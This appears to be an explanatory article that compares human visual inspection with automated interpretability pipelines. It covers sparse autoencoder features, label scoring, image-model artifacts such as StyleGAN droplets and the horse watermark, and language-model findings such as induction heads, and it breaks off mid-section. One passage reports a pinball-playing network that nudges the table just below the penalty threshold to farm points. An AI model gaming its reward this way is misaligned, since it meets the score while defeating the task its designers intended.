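# What human visual inspection catches that automated interpretability pipelines miss

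## What people look at and what pipelines compute

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers have traditionally done much of this by visual inspection, in which a person looks at raw examples, images, heatmaps or plots taken from inside the network and can notice things no one asked about. Since 2023, language models have taken over a growing share of the work. In an automated pipeline, one model writes a short description, called a label, for each small part of a network, and a model then scores the label. These pipelines process millions of parts, more than any team of people could read, and researchers disagree about what is lost when no person looks at the data.

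### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A neuron is one built-in unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A high activation means the neuron responds strongly to that input. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model used in the early labelling work, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

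The texts on which a neuron is most active often have nothing in common, so looking for what they share, the obvious way to find out what the neuron does, can fail. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

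A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most, the encoder turned 512 activations into 4,096 numbers. The decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept.

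Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and c is the list of feature activations (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). The first term penalises rebuilding error, the second penalises the total of the feature activations, and α sets the second term's weight.

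A toy example shows why the second term matters. A layer has two neurons, and its SAE has three features. The decoder adds each feature's direction, a pair of numbers, in proportion to the feature's activation. The directions are (1, 0) for feature A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. On the word "thunder" the two neurons output 3 and 4. The decoder can rebuild that pair exactly with A at 3 and B at 4, for a total activation of 7, or with C alone at 5. The penalty favours C, which has the lower total. If C is also active on "lightning" and "gale" and inactive elsewhere, a researcher has found a nameable concept, storms, that neither neuron showed by itself.

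Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M, a small model, with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. Whatever the SAE dropped is missing from all its features, so neither a person nor a pipeline will find it by examining them.

### What a researcher sees

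Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing the insides of language models, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar units, each with its own page. According to the site's documentation, *SAE Features*, a typical page shows basic statistics, the top-activating examples (the texts on which the feature responds most strongly), the words the feature makes more or less likely, and a label written by a language model. Visitors can also type their own text and see how the feature responds. In the examples, tokens on which the feature is active are coloured, with stronger colours for higher activations.

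One Neuronpedia page covers one of the 131,072 features in an SAE trained on layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The feature has two machine-written labels, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". The words it promotes support both labels. "Dashboard" is first at 2.17, and the list also includes "dashboards" at 1.60 and "DASH" at 1.23. The list of suppressed words includes "wine" and "Bitter", with no value below −0.36, and a reader can see in a second or two that this list is probably noise. The feature is active on 0.003% of tokens.

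The histogram of activations shows how often the feature is weakly, moderately or strongly active, whereas top-activating examples come only from its far right end. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Across the histogram, that share falls from 98% where the activation is above 5 to 25% where the feature is barely active. Reading random Arabic examples also showed that the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), where a different Arabic feature was active.

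The words a feature promotes are a clue to its effect on the model. Steering is a firmer test. A researcher raises or lowers the feature's activation while the model runs, then reads the output. Bricken and colleagues also held features at high values, and the generated text matched their interpretations of the features.

Two other kinds of picture are common in this literature. An attention map is a grid that shows, for each token, how much weight the model puts on every other token while processing it. A heatmap colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how strongly a unit responds to them or how much they seem to affect the output.

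### The label-and-score pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later pipelines adapt. The OpenAI team applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes its steps.

1. Collect examples. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token.
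2. Write a label. For each neuron they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens with a number beside each. GPT-4 answered with a short description.
3. Predict activations from the label. A second copy of GPT-4, the scorer, received the label and some new excerpts, without the true activations, and predicted a number for every token.
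4. Compare. The correlation between the predicted and the true numbers is the explanation score. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for a label that is no help.

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The team found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, but also found many interesting ones that GPT-4 had not explained well.

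Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features with small changes. They rounded activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and scored each label on five highly activating fragments and five random ones. They included the highly activating fragments because most features are active so rarely that ten random fragments would usually contain no strong activation. Among their first five features, one labelled as the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and another labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

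*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline that gives the explainer model 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Its scorers mostly make yes-or-no predictions, which is cheaper than predicting a number for every token. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole text activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

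### One feature by both routes

Suppose an SAE feature is active on the word "until" in instructions, just before the state that ends a step. It is active on 400 tokens of the collected text.

A researcher opens a feature's page. The top twenty examples are all recipes ("simmer until thick", "bake until golden"), and two of them are the same pancake recipe copied onto different websites. In the middle of the histogram, she finds a laboratory protocol with "stir until dissolved" and a furniture manual with "turn until it clicks". At the bottom, the feature activates weakly on "we waited until dark". The words it promotes are "golden", "smooth" and "dissolved". She types in a sentence about holding a button until a light turns green and sees the feature respond. After several minutes of inspection, she notes that the feature represents "until" in instructions and is strongest in recipes.

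In the pipeline, the explainer receives the top five examples, which are all recipes, and writes the label "the word 'until' in cooking recipes". The scorer then gets ten new texts. Five are strong examples, so they are also recipes, and the five random ones do not contain "until". The scorer's predictions fit well, and the label gets a score of 0.9. The database stores the label and score without any reference to the laboratory protocol or the furniture manual.

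The pipeline discarded information at three points, the first being when it passed on only five of 400 examples. Using more examples is not a simple fix. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone are concise but miss the rest of the distribution, while labels written from examples spread evenly over all activation strengths can be too broad to mean anything. They acknowledge that their 32-token windows also leave out whatever depends on longer stretches of text.

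Other evidence on the page may never reach the explainer. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older Neuronpedia method labelled "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the peak was the number 8. The feature was output-centric, meaning it is better described by what it makes the model say next. A newer method that also lists the following tokens labelled it "say 8".

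The second loss comes from reducing the examples to a single sentence. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall, since it fits every activating input, but low precision, since it also fits many inputs that don't activate the feature. "Stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, since it misses "stop" after "won't". A longer label could avoid both problems, but it would be harder to search and skim. In the invented case, the sentence also leaves out that one pancake recipe appears twice, so only nineteen of the twenty examples are distinct.

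Labelling models sometimes fail to produce a one-sentence label. One Neuronpedia page shows the model's rambling notes on its input lists where the label should be, which anyone who opened the page would notice at once.

The pipeline's last step is to reduce the results to one number. A score of 0.9 doesn't show which texts were in the test or what kinds were missing. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the label.

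The researcher discarded things too. She read perhaps thirty of the 400 texts, produced no comparable number, and might have written something different on another day. She also covered only one feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that an SAE usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features and that a manual sample usually covers around a hundred. They still argue for human oversight, because when language models both write and grade the labels, the process has no outside check. People did provide that check for the original pipeline. The contributions list in Bills and colleagues' paper credits Leo Gao, a member of the team, with first noticing that the labels were too broad.

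### Three views

Some researchers consider visual inspection indispensable because a single number hides most of the data, and the field is so young that nobody yet knows which numbers to trust. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, describes a case from their group at Anthropic in which summary statistics made a change to SAE training look promising, until the group inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

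Others think automation is good enough, or better than people, because no one can read millions of features and because labels improve as the models that write them improve. OpenAI's team made this argument in 2023, though it reported that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did.

The remaining view is that a convincing picture or a high score counts for little until the method has passed a controlled test, such as a sanity check on a network with random weights or an experiment that changes a feature and measures the effect. Olah and Jermyn themselves give a reason for this view when they note that some saliency maps (heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network) look richly structured but mostly reproduce the structure of the original photograph.

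Much of this disagreement is about questions of fact. How often does a label leave out something that a person reading the examples would see, and does the label's score drop when that happens? Do AI agents that choose and run their own experiments notice things they weren't told to look for? How often does visual inspection mislead people, and would a controlled test have caught the mistake? A practical question is where to spend the few hours of human attention that any project has.

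## The case for looking: artifacts first seen in images and heatmaps

Researchers who consider visual inspection indispensable argue that a metric measures only what someone chose in advance, so it misses any fault that doesn't change its value. Classification accuracy, for instance, counts right answers, whatever the network based them on. A person looking at a picture can see thousands of values at once and may notice an odd corner or a repeating pattern that nobody had thought to check for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) make this argument about image classifiers and game-playing networks in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They write that standard metrics can be "oblivious" to the difference between a network that solves a task as intended and one that exploits a quirk in its data.

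Computer vision has a long record of faults that people found by looking. People write up the artifacts they find but seldom the hours of looking that turn up nothing, so the record can show that looking finds real faults, but not how often. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, adds that reading visualizations is subjective and usually depends on inspection by the method's inventors. The experiment that followed each sighting therefore matters as much as the sighting.

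### Coarse filters and checkerboards

In 2012 a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-5 error (the share of photographs whose true class is missing from the program's five best guesses) was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how well each position matches the filter. The filters in this network's first layer covered 11 × 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, a step size called the stride.

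Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of what the first two layers of this design responded to. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be drawn as small images. For later layers, Zeiler and Fergus kept one activation, set the rest of the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. The first-layer pictures showed very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. The second-layer pictures showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely, like the ripples on a striped shirt in a photograph.

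Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the large stride. They cut the stride to two pixels and the filters to 7 × 7. The aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures, and the top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5% on the validation images. The problem had not been apparent from the old error rate, since the old design was the best of its day. But the drop in error doesn't isolate the effect of removing the aliasing, because they changed filter size and stride together, and their network also had denser connections in three later layers.

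In another of their pictures, the nine top-activating image patches for a unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. The reverse projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass behind the objects. To check that such projections were trustworthy, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test photographs. A unit's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the part of the image that appeared in its projection.

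Artifacts can also appear in a network's output. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) looked closely at images from several image-generating networks and saw a faint checkerboard pattern, strongest where the colours were strong. They traced it to deconvolution, an operation that enlarges an image by using each point of a small image to "paint" a square of the larger one.

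Suppose each input point in a row contributes to three output pixels, and each group of three starts two pixels after the previous one. The first point contributes to pixels 0, 1 and 2, the second to 2, 3 and 4, and the third to 4, 5 and 6. Pixels 2 and 4 get two contributions, while pixels 1, 3 and 5 get one. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels, arranged in a regular grid, get four times as many contributions as others. The unevenness occurs whenever the width of the square each point contributes to is not a multiple of the step between squares. A network could in principle learn weights that even out the result, but this is difficult in practice. Strong colours make the unevenness worse because a layer can produce the average colour from a fixed added value, while a colour far from the average needs a larger contribution from the deconvolution.

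Odena and colleagues generated images from untrained networks with random weights, and the checkerboard was already there. This suggested that the architecture caused it, rather than the training. They then replaced deconvolution with a step that enlarges the image by copying the nearest pixel and then applies filters. The images had artifacts at two scales when the last two layers used deconvolution, at one scale when only the last layer did, and no artifacts when neither did. The same replacement also removed the artifacts from the images of a network that repaints photographs in an artist's style.

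This case supports only part of the argument, because the article names no metric that had missed the pattern. However, some of these images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose training includes an automatic check of a sort. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The checkerboard pattern was still there after that training. In some experiments the discriminator even contributed to it. A discriminator whose first layer had a stride of 2 led to strong artifacts, while one with an ordinary first layer led to very mild ones.

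### Droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a GAN from NVIDIA, produced the most realistic artificial faces of its time, but many people noticed blobs in its images that looked like drops of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) displayed the network's feature maps (grids of activations, one for each filter). They found a droplet in every map from a resolution of 64 × 64 upward, even when the finished face looked clean.

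Nearly every StyleGAN image contained a droplet-like blob, but readers could not have guessed this from the scores used to evaluate the network. The field's main score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), runs real and generated images through a classifier and compares the two sets of internal activations. Lower is better. StyleGAN's FID on faces was 4.40, and it was 4.39 after the team removed the droplets. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble the training data, worsened slightly from 0.721 to 0.702, while recall, the share of the training data that the network can generate, improved from 0.399 to 0.425. On a set of car photographs, FID improved from 3.27 to 3.04.

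The team suspected normalization, which rescaled each feature map separately to a standard average and spread. This erases information about the maps' relative strengths, and a droplet lets the network get around that. If a map has 4,096 positions whose values have a standard deviation of 1, putting a value of 640 at a single position raises the standard deviation to about 10, so the rescaling shrinks every other value to about a tenth of its usual size. The network can therefore set the strength of the signal everywhere else by adjusting that one value.

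When the team took the normalization out, the droplets disappeared completely. Another observation fits the explanation. In perhaps 0.1% of the original network's images the droplet was missing, and those images were severely corrupted. Simply dropping normalization would have cost StyleGAN its ability to combine the coarse features of one face with the fine details of another, so the team replaced it with a weaker correction that acts on the filter weights:

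w″ = w′ / √(Σw′² + ε)

Here w′ is a weight after StyleGAN has scaled it for the chosen style, the sum covers all the weights that feed one output map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The correction depends on the spread expected from the weights, so a spike in the actual map no longer affects it, and producing one no longer helps the network. An independent analysis, *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021), also attributed the artifacts to the architecture, which promotes runaway growth in some activations.

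Karras and colleagues suggest that the scores fail because FID, precision and recall all depend on classifiers that respond more to texture than to shape, whereas people attend strongly to shape. They show pairs of generators with identical scores on all three measures but plainly different image quality. Comparing images also led them to a more useful metric, perceptual path length, which measures how much an image changes when the generator's input changes slightly. Its inventors had meant it as a test of smoothness, but the team noticed that images with low values tended to look right and images with high values tended to look broken. On cat photographs, the old and new networks could have the same FID of 8.53 but path lengths of 924 and 387. An artifact first found by eye can therefore become measurable, and the team went on to build a penalty related to path length into training.

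Another fault appeared only in motion, when the teeth or eyes of a smoothly turning face sometimes stayed fixed and then jumped to a new position. Karras and colleagues traced this to StyleGAN's practice of training at low resolution first and adding larger layers step by step. They replaced that scheme and redesigned both networks, and the FID on faces fell from 4.34 to 3.31. In this case the score did improve with the repair, although no one had found the fault from the score.

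### Bright patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into small patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token gathers information about the whole image, and its attention map shows which patches it draws on. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, did well on standard tests such as estimating depth and outlining objects, but badly with LOST, an algorithm that uses a network's internal maps to find objects without labelled training data. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST.

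DINOv2's poor LOST score was the first clue that something was wrong, and the attention maps then showed where the problem was. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports isolated bright patches in these maps, often in plain background where there was nothing to attend to. Two other families of vision transformer, with quite different training methods, had the same patches, but DINO did not.

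The team next looked for a measurable property that set the bright patches apart, and found that their tokens had unusually large norms (the norm is the overall size of a token's list of numbers). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as large as the rest. Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to test what information each held. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were more useful for recognising what the whole image showed. On a test of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% from one outlier and 17.1% from one ordinary token. The team concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

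To test this, they retrained the networks with a few blank tokens, which they called registers, added to the input. The outliers disappeared from the image patches and the attention maps became smooth. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%, but its LOST score on one standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. In OpenCLIP, another of the networks, registers also removed the outliers, but the LOST score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

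In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later found that fewer than ten neurons create the outliers in one OpenCLIP model. By editing the activations of such neurons, they could move the bright patches anywhere in the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Moving the outliers into one extra blank token made the maps clean without any retraining, but setting the same neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. The model needed the computation that produced the patches, even though they looked like a defect.

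Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models. They confirmed several of the findings, including that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model tend to sit in patches that resemble their neighbours. But Darcet and colleagues had treated bright patches in attention maps and tokens with large norms as the same thing. The two nearly coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, but in the next size down, Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright patches whose tokens had ordinary norms. They also found outliers in small models, although the original account had tied them to large ones. The artifact that people saw in 2023 was real, but the first explanation of it was too general. Inspecting the same model further would not have corrected that explanation, because the counterexamples were in other models.

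### The horse watermark

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object, including horses. One classifier was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The deep network was much better overall, with a mean average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) of 72.12% against 59.99%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

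In hindsight, the Fisher vector classifier's score of 80% on horses was a clue, because it was surprisingly high compared with 42% on dogs, 48% on cows and 50% on sheep. But horses might simply be easier to recognise, and the scores couldn't show which part of a photograph the classifier had relied on.

Bach and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits a classifier's output score into shares for the individual pixels. It works backwards from the output. Each unit passes its share of the score down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

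Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In this formula, Rⱼ is the share held by unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to it. If a unit holds a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel shares add up to the original score. Some heatmap methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the network, so the team tested the heatmaps by scrambling image regions in order of relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

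The deep network's heatmap of a horse photograph highlighted the horse, while nearly all the heat in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was in the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and many of those came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer did not change. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Test accuracy could not have revealed this reliance, because the tag was as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs. Bach and colleagues recommended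 using heatmaps during data collection and model selection, so that researchers can choose another model or add photographs that break the false link.

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who retold the case in 2019, wrote that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, even though it was in plain view. They suppose that people who checked the photographs looked at the animals because experience had taught them that the animals were what mattered. The case is limited in what it can prove about human vision, because people missed the tag in the raw images and found it only after an algorithm produced a heatmap that highlighted the corner.

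The heatmaps showed a related weakness in how the Fisher vector classifier recognized boats. It had learned to rely on water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. After seeing this, Bach and colleagues measured the classifier's reliance on background by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the box that marks an object by the average inside it. The ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. A program can compute this ratio from the heatmaps without anyone looking at them, but someone first had to suspect that the background mattered.

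Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a network that scored far above human level at Atari pinball. Its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, which a player uses to hit the ball. When the researchers watched those games, they saw the network nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a penalty, so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A person watching without the heatmaps might eventually have worked this out, but the team judges that it would have taken many more games.

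The watermark has also affected newer methods. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a network to flag horse photographs as unusual among ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the watermark in some horse photographs and bars and fences in others, which are common in pictures of show jumping. The team already knew about the watermark and chose the dataset for it, so this was a replication.

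### Letting a program sort the heatmaps

Checking a whole dataset this way means looking at thousands of heatmaps, which Lapuschkin and colleagues say is laborious and does not scale. They propose spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person has only a few groups to look at.

The program first computes a heatmap for every photograph of a class and shrinks it, in the experiments to a grid of 20 × 20 values. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and records the links in a table W, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. A second table, D, lists how many links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of L = D − W are numbers that summarise the structure of the links, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs give eigenvalues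 of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump, called an eigengap. A large eigengap marks a class in which the classifier seems to use distinct strategies.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The program produced four groups, and the researchers could tell from a few members what each group had in common. In one, the classifier had responded to a horse and rider, and in another, to hurdles and other equipment of the sport. In the other two, it had responded to the copyright tag, in upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs instead of the heatmaps, it found only one large group. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs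 look alike.

The team already knew about the horses, but the aeroplane fault was a new discovery, and it was in the deep network, which had done well in the earlier comparison. The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had large gaps, and one group of heatmaps had heat along the image borders. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a band of smooth blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

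People had already gone through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding artifact in the aeroplane class. It is fair to credit automation with the discovery, since SpRAy examined every heatmap, while the people had lost patience or been attending to something else. But SpRAy only produced groups, without explaining them. A person had to recognise the blue borders as padding and see that padding has nothing to do with aeroplanes.

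## The case for looking: unexpected structure found in language models

Researchers can look at a photograph directly, but they have to choose a calculation that turns a language model's internal numbers into a plot or a list before there is anything to inspect. This makes looking and calculating harder to separate in language models than in computer vision. Some of the best-known discoveries about these models began when someone noticed an oddity. In others, a program found candidates and people then recognised what they were.

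### Odd tokens near the centre

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes a fault that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) found by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and related tokens tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each cluster around a centroid, the average of its members. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centroid.

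They expected a typical member of each cluster but kept getting the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no apparent connection with the clusters and usually did not belong to them. They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, then found that many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

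When asked to repeat the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT returned "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other odd tokens with evasions, insults or the spelling of an unrelated word.

Rumbelow and Watkins then automated the search. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it and used a program to compare the answers with the originals, which left a few thousand candidates. They sent these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. About 241 of those were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", and about 133 were "truly weird". Their partial explanation is that the vocabulary came from scraped web text, including online shops and gaming logs, while the training text was more carefully selected, so these tokens rarely appeared in training. They had no good argument for why this would put the tokens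 near the centre.

The sweep was simple and didn't depend on the clusters. Anyone with access to the model could have run it earlier, but until someone looked at the clusters, nobody had a reason to suspect that a model that writes fluent essays would fail to repeat a word. The program then covered more cases than a person could check by reading.

### Periodic patterns in modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7, since 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised that 30% but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. The team wanted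 to know what method the network had learned.

The clue came from looking at plots. In a talk titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) recalled that other researchers' plots of such embeddings already showed circles. A heatmap of one neuron's activation for every pair of inputs also had an obvious repeating pattern. His reaction was "this looks periodic, let's apply a Fourier transform and see what happens". The project's first write-up, *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, also names the periodic activations as the key motivating observation.

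A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. An arbitrary list usually needs many waves, but the network's embeddings needed only six frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

These frequencies revealed that the model turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. At frequency k, the number n becomes the angle 360° × kn/113. When k = 1, for example, 100 becomes 318.6° and 20 becomes 63.7°. They add up to 382.3°, which is 22.3° past a full turn, the angle for 7. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the model needs no extra step to subtract 113 from the sum.

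The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two inputs and w = 2πk/113. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 1, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998. The network adds the scores at frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which reinforce each other at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

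Nanda and colleagues backed up the pattern with further evidence. A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Knowing the method also let them define new measurements, such as the network's loss (its prediction error) when it can use only the five frequencies. These measurements changed smoothly well before the jump in accuracy, so the method was already forming in the network while its test results were still poor.

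This neuron's activation repeats at regular intervals, a pattern visible only across the whole grid of inputs. A label written from its five strongest inputs would have been based on just five pairs of numbers, too few to show the repetition.

The circle has held up in later work. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes it as established and explains how it emerges from random starting weights in a two-layer network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. The original network was also tiny and had a single task whose mathematics was already familiar, so a researcher who saw the pattern had a good chance of being able to interpret it.

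### The bump in the loss curve

As a language model trains, its loss normally falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that models with more than one layer had a small bump in the loss curve between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the only stretch where the curve did not flatten steadily. Because the loss is an average over a great many tokens, even an ability like arithmetic would barely show in it, so a visible bump meant that something widespread had changed.

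During the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) before the window to about 0.4 afterwards, then stayed there in models of very different sizes.

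The third change was the appearance of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Suppose a model reads the name "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reads "D" again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with information about the one before it. The induction head searches for a token that followed a previous "D", finds "urs", and makes it more likely as the next token. This takes two heads in succession, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do it, and one-layer models had no bump.

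The same group had found induction heads before it saw the bump, by mathematically analyzing small two-layer models. The curves added the timing, which connected this known mechanism to a broad change in ability. Calculation also helped, since the team marked the window on its plots by how fast the in-context score was changing.

Olsson and colleagues also read the model's individual predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, comparing those from just before the window with those from just after. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The model had become better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The team calls this passage an anecdote, but an average loss could not have shown that some predictions had got worse.

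The three changes may have happened together without one causing the others, perhaps because the model had just learned to combine layers, which would help many mechanisms at once. To test this, the team changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. When the team removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

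The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each and did not run the removal experiment on them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found that a sudden drop in loss also coincided with the formation of induction circuits in a controlled task. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output left accuracy at 99.98%, so the model was relying on the second layer's heads to solve the task.

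### Days of the week on a circle

A program selected what researchers plotted when they found the weekday circle, though the discovery is often described as something they saw in a plot. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction in a model's activations. Their definition excludes concepts that split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as the names of dog breeds might.

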